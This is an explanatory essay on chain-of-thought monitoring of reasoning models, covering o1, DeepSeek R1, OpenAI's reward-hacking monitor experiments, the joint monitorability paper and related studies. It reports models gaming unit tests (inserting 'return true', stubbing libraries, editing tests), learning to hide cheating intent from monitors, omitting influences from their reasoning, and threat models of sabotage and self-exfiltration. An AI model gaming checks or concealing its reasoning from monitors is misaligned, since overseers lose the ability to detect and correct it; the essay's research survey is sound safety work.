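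When OpenAI announced o1, it said that a hidden chain of thought could allow the company to "read the mind" of the model, and that in future it might monitor the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating a user. OpenAI concluded that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought, because monitoring would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered.

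The argument depended on the chain of thought being faithful and legible. OpenAI included no measurements of faithfulness or legibility in the announcement, and earlier research had found that models' explanations could omit the real reason for an answer. OpenAI did run chain-of-thought safety evaluations on the version of o1 it released in December 2024.

OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. Reasoning that had not been trained to be acceptable might contain things the company would not want users to read, and hiding it reduced the pressure to train those things out. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons.

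OpenAI also had a substantial competitive reason to hide o1's full chains of thought. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* points out that a limited amount of fine-tuning on reasoning text can turn a base model into a competent reasoner. DeepSeek used this process, called distillation, to train several small models on about 800,000 examples of its own model's outputs. The smallest had only 1.5 billion parameters but solved 28.9 percent of the AIME problems, three times GPT-4o's score. A rival with access to o1's full chains of thought could have tried to train models on them in the same way. Because OpenAI's commercial interest and its interest in monitoring both favoured secrecy, the decision reveals little about how much weight safety had.

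OpenAI acknowledged that hiding o1's raw reasoning had disadvantages. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not see. Outside researchers also could not test monitors on the raw reasoning. R1, released four months later, was a strong reasoning model that they could run themselves and whose full chains of thought they could read.

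Parts of the o1 announcement are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the safety section, OpenAI reports that it integrated its model behaviour policies into the chain of thought, teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI credited this approach with making o1-preview, the early version, harder to misuse. On a difficult set of harmful prompts, 93 percent of its responses were safe, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o.

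OpenAI may have taught o1 to reason about the rules without rewarding it for obeying them in its chain of thought. Or the statement about policy compliance may have been more a principle for future training than a description of what OpenAI had already done. The announcement does not settle this. At the least, OpenAI had influenced how o1 reasoned about safety rules, so the model's chains of thought are less reliable evidence of how it would have reasoned about them without that influence.

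### What the advance required

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was cheap. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. Creating training examples brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek estimated would cost $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This estimate first appeared in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

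Epoch AI had earlier estimated the cost at about $1 million. It had to guess how many outputs DeepSeek generated at each step, and assumed 64 for each of 1,024 questions. DeepSeek actually generated 16 for each of 32 questions.

However, the $294,000 does not include the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI calculated that V3's main training run used about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at the same price. That is about 18 times the computing time of everything that followed. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the base model at about $6 million, while The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars for the V3 project. The R1 total also excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on different chips.

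The base model had to be good because reinforcement learning needs some right answers to start from. DeepSeek-V3-Base began with a 15.6 percent success rate on the AIME. If every problem were equally hard, a group of 16 outputs would contain at least one right answer about 93 percent of the time. A model that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would get a right answer in fewer than 2 percent of groups, and it could not learn how to solve the problem from the rest.

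DeepSeek ran into this difficulty in its early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. As their outputs grew longer, the models repeated themselves and could not use the extra text. The method began to work when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

However, a small model could evidently learn to reason at length if it already knew enough about the subject. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, and it reached 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version trained to follow instructions.

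This experiment also addressed a suspicion that DeepSeek's models had merely copied OpenAI's. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models. But Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's published examples. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data stopped in July 2024, so R1-Zero could not have learned from them that way either, though it may have benefited from the answers of older OpenAI models.

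Small models reasoned better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs than after reinforcement learning of their own. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0 percent on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 72.6 percent. Fine-tuning also took less compute, but it required a strong reasoning model to already exist.

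The algorithm was probably not the main obstacle. An older method from 2017, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well a partly written output will turn out. This is difficult when the first model may later reverse its reasoning. GRPO avoids this estimate by comparing finished outputs. In DeepSeek's test on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO made the work cheaper and easier, but a well-funded laboratory could probably have managed without it.

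Guo and colleagues conclude that their approach also needed hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. They add that it prompted further work in 2025 by Hugging Face, Liu and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues. Checking remains difficult in areas such as writing, where no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one. When DeepSeek used a model to judge helpfulness, the judge's scores rose during training while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore limited training with that judge to a few hundred steps.

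## OpenAI's 2025 experiment in monitoring a model during training

When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it suggested it might one day monitor the model's chain of thought for signs of manipulation. By March 2025, it was using a monitor to catch a reasoning model cheating during training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes two experiments. In the first, a monitor read a model's chain of thought during training on coding tasks and flagged many attempts to cheat. In the second, the researchers withheld a model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its chain of thought. That model cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating.

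### Cheating on coding tasks

The first experiment used a frontier model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini. In each task, the model received a partly written code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are short programs that each check one piece of a larger program. The model alternated between writing a chain of thought and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file.

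OpenAI wanted working code, but code can pass tests without working, which left room for reward hacking. In one task, the model was supposed to write code that analysed polynomials, and its reasoning noted that the tests called only a function named "verify". A forum thread, *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, quotes the next part of that reasoning: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, the model inserted "return true", so the check succeeded whatever the rest of the code did.

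The model found other shortcuts. It ended a program early in a way that counted as success, and it replaced the data-analysis library Pandas with an imitation that did nothing. Two hacks spread to nearly all the training environments before OpenAI's staff noticed them and fixed the bugs that allowed them.

OpenAI doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem, since people exploit incentives too. In 1902 the government in Hanoi paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and people began to farm rats. A commenter in the forum thread objected that the rat farmers already wanted money, while a model does not start out wanting reward. Training just strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. The evidence fits this reading, because OpenAI also searched the chains of thought for signs that the model was aware of its own training and flagged only a few hundred samples over the whole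 run, most of them false positives. The model was trying to pass the tests, but that doesn't show that it cared about the reward.

### How a weaker model caught a stronger one

OpenAI used an older model, GPT-4o, with a simple prompt as the monitor and compared two versions. The action monitor received the agent's actions, such as its code changes and commands. The CoT monitor also received the chain of thought, so any difference between the two came from that addition.

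The CoT monitor had much higher recall than the action monitor. It caught many hacks that the action monitor missed, and missed hardly any that the action monitor caught. But OpenAI's chart covers only hacks that at least one monitor caught, and the examples in its announcement all come from flagged runs, so neither can show how much cheating both monitors missed.

A monitor that sees a code change without the reasoning behind it has to work out what the code does and whether it solves the problem. That can take nearly as much skill as writing the code. OpenAI gives the example of finding a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code. In the experiment, the agent had already worked out how to cheat and often wrote its conclusion in plain English ("Let's hack"), so the monitor, GPT-4o, often only had to understand that sentence. OpenAI expects the advantage of reading the chain of thought to grow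 as agents' actions become more complex.

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the text contains evidence of cheating. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models on faulty rewards and compared a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-5.6-luna. On coding tasks, the stronger monitor did somewhat better because some chains of thought contained a draft of the program that it could check. In another task, the models had learned to prefer answers by Google's Gemini to answers by Anthropic's Claude, regardless of quality. This preference rarely appeared in their chains of thought, and the stronger monitor caught no more of the cheating than the weaker one.

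In the first experiment, the monitor's outputs did not affect the reward, but they could still influence later models indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers use a monitor to find and fix hacks, the hacks that survive from one training run to the next may increasingly be ones the monitor cannot detect. This pressure is presumably much weaker than a direct penalty.

### Putting the verdict into the reward

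OpenAI then tested whether a monitor that detects cheating so well could also help train it away. The setting was simpler than in the first experiment. The agent was not a frontier model, and the environment offered one easy hack, which was to edit the tests despite an instruction not to. The monitor read only the agent's chain of thought, not its actions.

The agent received a reward of 1 if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing wrong, and 0 otherwise.

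| What the agent does | Reward from tests alone | Reward with the monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats, with visible intent | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats, without visible intent | 1 | 1 |

Under the new reward, cheating with visible intent earned no more than failing, but cheating without visible intent still earned the full reward. An agent could therefore improve its score by solving more tasks honestly or by showing less of its intent, and training produced both changes. The agent trained with the new reward completed more tasks honestly and cheated less often than an agent trained on the tests alone, but almost all of its remaining cheating went undetected. In the example OpenAI published, a reader cannot tell from the chain of thought that the agent is about to cheat.

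OpenAI found that light pressure could produce a model that was both more capable and better behaved, while strong pressure taught the model to hide its intent. A developer would have trouble telling where light pressure ends and strong pressure begins. Suppose an agent cheats in 400 of 1,000 runs and the monitor flags 380 of them. After training against the monitor, the agent cheats in 200 runs and the monitor flags 10. Cheating has halved, but a developer who sees only the flags will think it has fallen by 97 percent. OpenAI's researchers could see how often the agent actually cheated because they had chosen a hack that is easy to identify from its actions.

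The result may partly reflect the mild penalty for detected cheating. If an agent can solve a problem honestly once in 100 attempts, and the monitor misses one in ten attempts at cheating, honest work earns 0.01 on average and cheating earns 0.1. Training then favours cheating, particularly the cheating that the monitor misses. If the agent instead lost a full point for each detected attempt, cheating would average −0.8, and the agent might give it up before learning to do it undetected.

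A heavier penalty did not prevent this in *HACKTRACE* (2026), which trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on coding problems. In one version, a crude classifier scored text by its words, and the penalty based on that score was worth up to ten times the reward for passing. By step 240, 46 percent of the passing runs in training were cheating again, and the classifier gave 339 of 344 cheating runs a score below 0.5. The comparison is loose because GPT-4o is far better at interpreting text than this classifier. A probe (a small classifier applied to a model's internal states) that was not used in that training still flagged 96 percent of the cheating runs.

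When the probe itself supplied the penalty, cheating fell to zero in a longer run and 21.3 percent of runs passed honestly. At half the penalty weight, though, the probe did worse than the paper's comparison penalty, which was based on asking the model to report on itself.

The hack in OpenAI's experiment was also so easy that the agent didn't need to plan it in writing, since editing a test takes hardly any reasoning. A commenter on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* at first suspected that the penalised model was passing itself coded messages, but withdrew the idea after rereading the example. Whether a model writes openly about an easy hack depends on its propensity to do so, and the penalty trained that propensity away. A monitor might remain more effective if hacks are harder, or if cheating is so rare that the model has few chances to learn how to cheat unnoticed.

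It is an open question what would happen if the monitor could also see the agent's actions. Such a monitor would easily have caught this hack. But when a hack is hard to recognise from the actions, pressure on the chain of thought could leave the monitor little better than one that sees only actions.

### The recommendation and its cost

OpenAI advised developers of frontier reasoning models not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought, at least until researchers understand the effects better. It urged "extreme caution" even with light pressure, because developers will find it hard to tell when a model has begun to hide its intent.

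The advice has a drawback, since the penalised agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less. A developer who follows the advice accepts more cheating in exchange for being able to see it. That is worthwhile only if the developer then acts on what the monitor finds, by blocking the cheating runs or fixing the faulty tests.

Another drawback is that unrestricted reasoning may be unfit to show to users. OpenAI suggested giving them a cleaned-up version or a summary like the ones o1's users already saw.

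When users see only a summary of a model's reasoning, its failures can be harder to diagnose. One commenter in the forum thread could not work out why o3-mini kept failing at part of a task. He tried Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning he could read, saw that the task needed a longer chain of thought than o3-mini was writing, and switched to Claude. He found this encouraging for monitoring, because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may win customers even if its models score slightly lower on benchmarks.

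Another commenter welcomed OpenAI's recommendation but doubted that companies would keep following it under competition. He expected researchers to discover within a few years that models perform better if they reason in a shorthand people can't read, or without text. Executives would then have to choose between giving up readable reasoning, falling behind, and agreeing with rivals and governments to keep it. He thought most would give it up.

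Safety could also be a reason to make exceptions to the recommendation. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of training on the reasoning itself could make models much better aligned. They suggest that a large gain in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. OpenAI's experiment does not rule this out, because it tested only a penalty based on a monitor's verdict. Developers can also put training pressure on the reasoning by accident, which is the subject of Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

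### Other models and other kinds of pressure

OpenAI studied only its own models, one kind of misbehaviour (cheating on coding tasks) and one kind of pressure. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* noted that the work had not been peer reviewed. In *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, a talk at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, Baker described CoT monitoring as highly effective in both training and deployment, but the published abstract gives no figures.

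Researchers have since seen models from other developers hide cheating when trained against a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to pass a visible set of programming tests without alerting a CoT monitor. They then used a hidden set of tests to identify cheating. In the version they selected for further study, 86.3 percent of the solutions were cheats. The monitor flagged 1.4 percent of the cheats and 2.9 percent of the other solutions, so it had become slightly more likely to flag a solution that was not a cheat. The researchers picked this version because it concealed so much, so it represents a severe case rather than a typical one.

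Yan and Hewitt cite several more studies in which training against a monitor made chains of thought less informative. They also cite Kaufmann and colleagues, who attribute this effect to a conflict between the reward for the chain of thought and the reward for the output. OpenAI's second experiment had such a conflict, because the model could earn reward by cheating on the tests but was penalized for writing about it in its chain of thought. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward created no such conflict.

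OpenAI's more encouraging result, that a model will often write down its intention to cheat if its chain of thought is not penalized, has not held up as well. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models, two from OpenAI and one from Nvidia, on rewards that contradicted the instructions, with no penalty on the chain of thought. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. A coding task rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others. The models learned to cheat in 59 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task, but a monitor that read their chains of thought flagged only 18 percent of the cheating on average. In the word-limit task, the models kept reasoning about how to stay within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long.

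The difference probably comes from the kind of cheating. OpenAI's frontier model had to think to find a loophole in an unfamiliar repository, but training could teach a model to write too many words without the model ever reasoning about it. Yan and Hewitt's monitor also could not see the final answers, and a simple word count would have exposed the longest ones. Still, their result means a developer can follow OpenAI's advice exactly and end up with a model whose chain of thought reveals little about its cheating.

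Some pressure on the chain of thought may even help monitoring. Yan and Hewitt had another model study samples from training and their rewards, then describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained new models to include that description in their reasoning. The monitor flagged 85 percent of the cheating, up from 18 percent, but it also raised more false alarms, including some on models trained with a correct reward.

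*Monitorability Is Trainable* used a reward that does not involve a monitor. A chain of thought scores well if it makes the model's actual output more predictable than other chains for the same question do. When the researchers applied this reward to the Qwen model that had learned to conceal its cheating, the cheating rate fell from 86.3 to 26.6 percent. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but it flagged 37.4 percent, up from 1.4 percent, while its false-positive rate rose only to 3.9 percent.

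## The July 2025 joint paper and its argument that readable reasoning is fragile

On 15 July 2025, four months after OpenAI published its monitoring experiment, Korbak and colleagues released *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a short position paper signed by 41 researchers. It contains no new experiments and argues that developers should protect the readable reasoning that OpenAI's experiment had relied on. The paper gives reasons to expect that a model's chain of thought (CoT) will reveal serious misbehaviour, describes four ways developers could lose that benefit, and recommends that they measure monitorability and consider it when they train and release models.

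### Who signed, and why it mattered

Twenty-two of the 41 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Others came from Meta, Amazon, the UK's AI Security Institute (where Korbak worked before joining OpenAI) and independent safety groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also signed; Nolan (2025), in *Researchers from top AI labs*, describes him as a safety adviser to xAI. Four more researchers endorsed the paper: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence; John Schulman of Thinking Machines; and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic.

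Agreement across rival companies mattered because keeping reasoning readable may cost money. Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). A model that does not reason in human language might perform about as well for less money, so a company that refuses to build one could lose customers to a rival that builds one. Everyone might be better off if all the companies refused, but each has a reason not to go first. A public statement by senior staff at several rivals makes it somewhat easier for each company to expect restraint from the others.

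The statement was not binding, however, because the authors spoke for themselves and not for their employers. Some evidence suggests that the idea had already influenced decisions at OpenAI. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sound alarm*, Jakub Pachocki, one of the OpenAI authors, says the potential of faithful chains of thought had "significantly influenced the design of our reasoning models", starting with o1-preview.

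### The argument in three premises

The paper's central argument can be put like this:

1. To cause the most severe harms, an AI system has to plan and reason at length.
2. A transformer can reason at length only if it writes intermediate steps in its chain of thought.
3. By default, people can understand what it writes.

If all three premises are true, a model will have to write something a monitor can read before it can cause severe harm. Korbak and colleagues call the combination of the second and third premises the externalized reasoning property.

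The second premise has the best support, because it follows from how information moves through a transformer. But it applies only to "sufficiently difficult" tasks, and the difficulty required rises as models learn to do more within a single run through their layers. The third premise describes current models and doesn't follow from their design.

Korbak and colleagues treat the first premise as an open question. They think it is likely to hold for harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own parameters to an outside computer. In mid-2025, they wrote that models were unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack even without safeguards, and that any model able to do so would probably depend on advanced planning. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak and colleagues also say the premise holds less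 well as developers give agents more high-stakes work.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the harmful part of the reasoning is among the parts the model writes down. For example, an agent might move a company's records to a new database and leave itself a hidden account there. The move takes hundreds of steps, many of which the agent has to write out, but it might decide to add the account without writing anything.

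In practice, models often write such things down anyway. The paper quotes one that wrote "Let's sabotage" and another that explained it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. The authors admit they don't know how much of this openness comes from necessity and how much from propensity. If it is mostly propensity, the three premises explain little of monitoring's success so far, and a change in training could end that success.

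Besides exposing a plot, a chain of thought can show that a model has memorised a test, that a bug made it fail, or that it knows it is being tested. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning as part of METR's evaluation of the model. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also exposed many cases of cheating.

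### Four ways to lose readable reasoning

More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning text drift away from ordinary language, which would undermine the third premise. Developers trained earlier assistants almost entirely on text that people had written or rated, which gave legible writing an advantage. Outcome-based training removes that advantage, and its effect could grow as developers put more computing power into it.

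In July 2025, the evidence for drift was modest, consisting mainly of the experiments from 2020 and 2022 that the paper cites and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's tendency to mix English and Chinese. By November, Korbak said that models were already using words in idiosyncratic ways, though it was unclear how much this hampered monitors. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention that OpenAI later printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning in a report on misbehaving agents, presumably because readers would have struggled without them.

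Developers can also damage monitorability by training the chain of thought directly. They may want it to be shorter, follow a certain style, contain only valid steps or avoid offensive remarks. Rewarding any of these qualities can favour text that looks right over text that shows how the model reached its answer. For example, a penalty on length might lead a model to skip the steps that a monitor needs. This threat had the strongest evidence at the time, because OpenAI had just found that a model learned to hide its cheating when training penalised it for revealing its intent in the chain of thought.

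Training can put pressure on the chain of thought even if the reward depends only on the answer. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns never to sound manipulative in its replies may also stop sounding manipulative in its reasoning, regardless of how it then acts. Human raters who can see the reasoning may mark down a good answer because the thoughts behind it are alarming. A preference model trained on their ratings can then pass that bias on to new models, even if it is never given a chain of thought. Training also exerts this kind of indirect pressure when it gradually selects for hacks that a monitor misses.

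The joint paper offered plausible mechanisms for this indirect pressure but hardly any measurements. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2025 study by Drori and colleagues for the route through shared parameters. They also list two threats not named in the joint paper: accidentally grading the chain of thought, and rewards that contradict the developer's instructions.

New architectures would remove the second premise altogether. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal vector that produced it contains thousands of numbers. A model that could carry such vectors forward, instead of reducing them to a word at each step, might reason more efficiently and would not need to verbalise its thoughts. By July 2025, Hao and colleagues (2024) and Geiping and colleagues (2025) had built research models that did more of their reasoning in this latent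 form, which showed that the approach was feasible but not that any leading company was about to adopt it.

Korbak considers this threat "probably most worrying", and there is a practical reason to agree with him. A developer that notices reasoning becoming less readable during training can go back to an earlier version of the model. But it chooses the architecture before training starts, and by the time it can measure its effect on readability in a full-sized model, it has already spent most of the money.

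### What the paper asked developers to do

Korbak and colleagues made three recommendations:

- Develop standard evaluations of monitorability.
- Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.
- Use the results in decisions about training and deployment.

The paper suggested several ways to test how well a chain of thought can be monitored. Researchers could have a language model rate how clear the chain is, measure how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, alter the chain to see whether the answer changes, or check directly how much misbehaviour a monitor catches. The paper also called for red teams (people who test a safety measure by trying to defeat it), because a monitor's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would catch a model that is trying to avoid detection.

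The third recommendation is the most demanding. For example, the paper says a developer might reconsider an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and explain its decision in the system card if it goes ahead. It might release an earlier version of a model if later training made the reasoning harder to monitor. But it could also accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

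These are examples of judgement, not rules. The authors set no minimum score, and say that nobody yet knows how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given use. A company could therefore measure a steep decline in monitorability, publish the result, release the model anyway and still claim to have followed the advice.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* takes no position on whether to show raw reasoning to users. Users might spot problems and report them, but showing them the reasoning would bring back the pressure to make it look safe, which OpenAI had reduced by hiding o1's reasoning.

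### The limits the authors acknowledged

A harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe if the model could have done its harmful reasoning internally, and the authors warn that monitoring could then create a false sense of safety. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models do more complex reasoning in their activations. They think future models may learn to avoid writing down their reasoning when they don't need to, and to disguise it when they do. They therefore support CoT monitoring only as an addition to other safety research.

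Their last reservation is that protecting monitorability too firmly could rule out process supervision, which means rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its result. OpenAI's Bowen Baker, one of the joint paper's senior authors, had worked on this method in 2023. It might be especially useful where nobody can easily judge the result. Suppose an AI system spends a month on a research project and recommends a strategy whose effects will take ten years to appear. A reward for the outcome would come far too late, but people could reward each step of the reasoning that they judged sensible and honest.

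A company that had promised never to train on the chain of thought could not use this method, so Korbak and colleagues do not recommend preserving monitorability in all circumstances. Their caution is reasonable, but it gives developers an easy excuse for not preserving it. OpenAI's penalised model also cheated less, and a developer could describe that as an improvement in alignment while failing to detect the cheating that remained.

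### Models that did not mention their hints

The best-known evidence against CoT monitoring came from Anthropic earlier in 2025. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and checked whether models that used a hint acknowledged it in their reasoning. According to VentureBeat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The rate was lower for more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system.

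Four of Chen's co-authors signed the joint paper, and two more, Bowman and Schulman, endorsed it. They evidently thought the two papers were compatible.

This is probably because a model can follow a hint, like the biased examples that Turpin and colleagues used, without extended reasoning, so the experiment tested only its tendency to write things down. Korbak argues that researchers have overstated the case against chains of thought by focusing on tasks that do not require them.

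*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that a model can fail to mention a hint without being unfaithful, because the model's internal computation may not translate neatly into steps and any written account has to leave things out. That is a fair point about faithfulness, but it is less reassuring for monitoring. If the account leaves out an influence that matters, a monitor misses it whether or not the omission counts as unfaithful.

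The test may also be losing its usefulness. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 uses such clues far less often than earlier models did, and in some settings "essentially not at all". That leaves few cases to examine, but the post argues that these evaluations still mostly work.

### Harder tasks reveal more

Two studies from the summer of 2025 supported the joint paper's distinction between necessity and propensity. In August, METR reported an experiment in which models received clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. The clues varied in how much reasoning they required. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text "almost always" contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using the clue.

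Unlike Anthropic, METR did not require the model to acknowledge the clue, only to leave enough evidence for a monitor to infer its use. If a model works through a coded clue, a monitor can infer this from the decoding even if the model never writes "I am using the clue". The contrast with the 25 percent figure therefore comes partly from METR's more lenient standard and partly from its harder task.

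Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* a week before the joint paper, and several of them signed both. They tested, among other things, whether a model could hide that it was reasoning about a particular topic. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* summarises their results as showing that models were perfectly or almost perfectly monitorable on tasks that required a chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues attributed earlier failures to rationalisation.

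These findings are encouraging because dangerous plans are more likely to resemble a complicated clue than a remark about a professor. But both studies used artificial tasks chosen so that the hidden reasoning was difficult. Neither tested tasks that are difficult as a whole but in which the part a monitor needs to detect is easy or diffuse.

### Failures when the chain of thought is necessary

In October 2026, Lennart Bürger and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, examined that gap. Their *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* replaces the division between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels. The examples in the table come from a task in which a model diagnoses a patient and a monitor tries to tell whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

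| Level | What the model needs its chain of thought for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must convert laboratory values first, but can then take age into account in one step |
| 2 | Processing the factor that the monitor is looking for | Age subtly biases the written working and cannot be added at the end |
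| 3 | A run of consecutive steps mainly about that factor | The model must reason at some length about the patient's age |

The researchers chose tasks with many possible answers so that models could rarely guess correctly. The models had to diagnose thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient, choose among 48 illnesses, and work out an Olympic athlete's sport from details such as height and age. The researchers counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of answering correctly without one.

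To find out whether a fact mattered, they deleted it from the prompt and sampled the model about a thousand times or more with and without it. The share of correct answers that must have depended on the fact is at least

R = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the fact

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 50 percent of attempts when it knows the patient's sex and in 40 percent when it does not. R is then (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20 percent. If the model's reasoning is monitorable, at least 20 percent of the chains that lead to the correct diagnosis should treat the patient's sex as a reason. If only 2 percent do, the monitorability score is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 out of 1.

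On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, and a note about a query on thyroxine (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 percent. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. The model needed to write out its reasoning to reach these answers, so rationalisation cannot explain the omissions.

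A further experiment tested whether the model considered the patient's sex only at the last moment. The researchers took chains written without that fact, stopped each one where the model had settled on an answer, and then inserted the fact. This produced about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and about 14 percent for the thyroxine note, so most of the influence must have come in while the model was writing, through reasoning that did not acknowledge it.

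Bürger and colleagues do not know why this happens. They used four models with at most 31 billion parameters, because the sampling alone took a lot of compute, and they studied only benign behaviour. Nothing in the experiments gave the models a reason to conceal a patient's sex, and a bias in a diagnosis is very different from a plan to sabotage a company.

That limits what the result means for the joint paper. The researchers expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the run of steps is long enough, and they think Emmons and colleagues probably tested that level. A long intrusion in which each move depends on the last may well belong at level 3. The first premise should then be that severe harms require sustained reasoning about the harmful part, not merely a difficult task, which is stricter than Korbak and colleagues' version.

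Some serious failures might not meet this stricter condition. An AI system that helps a company choose between research projects could be slightly biased towards those that give AI systems more autonomy. Each recommendation might come with pages of necessary and sensible reasoning, none of which would reveal the bias. A monitor would have to compare many decisions to find it.

The result also matters to people who use a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), by Barez and colleagues, estimates that 244 out of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought regarded them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 out of 42 papers did. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning to find out whether the patient's sex affected a diagnosis could easily get the wrong answer. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, co-authored both this paper and the joint one. The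 two positions are compatible because a chain of thought can be a poor explanation of a model's answer and still reveal that the model is planning to do something harmful.

### From position paper to industry norm

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in September 2025, argue that the right policy for this coordination problem depends on the "monitorability tax", meaning what a developer gives up to keep reasoning monitorable, relative to the benefit to society. If the tax is small, voluntary agreements between companies might be enough. If it is large, governments may need domestic rules or international agreements, and ways to verify compliance. They recommend preparing that verification now, since nobody knows how large the tax will be.

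The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, adopted much of the joint paper's position on 27 January 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends four norms:

- Develop monitorability evaluations and publish the results.
- All else equal, do not train chains of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.
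- Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

The third norm goes further than the joint paper, which asked developers only to consider such a choice and document it. The brief gives the example of a developer who might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. But "all else equal" is a weak condition in a competitive industry, where a new architecture is attractive because it offers other advantages. The Frontier Model Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations, and it leaves the same room for process supervision as Korbak and colleagues did.

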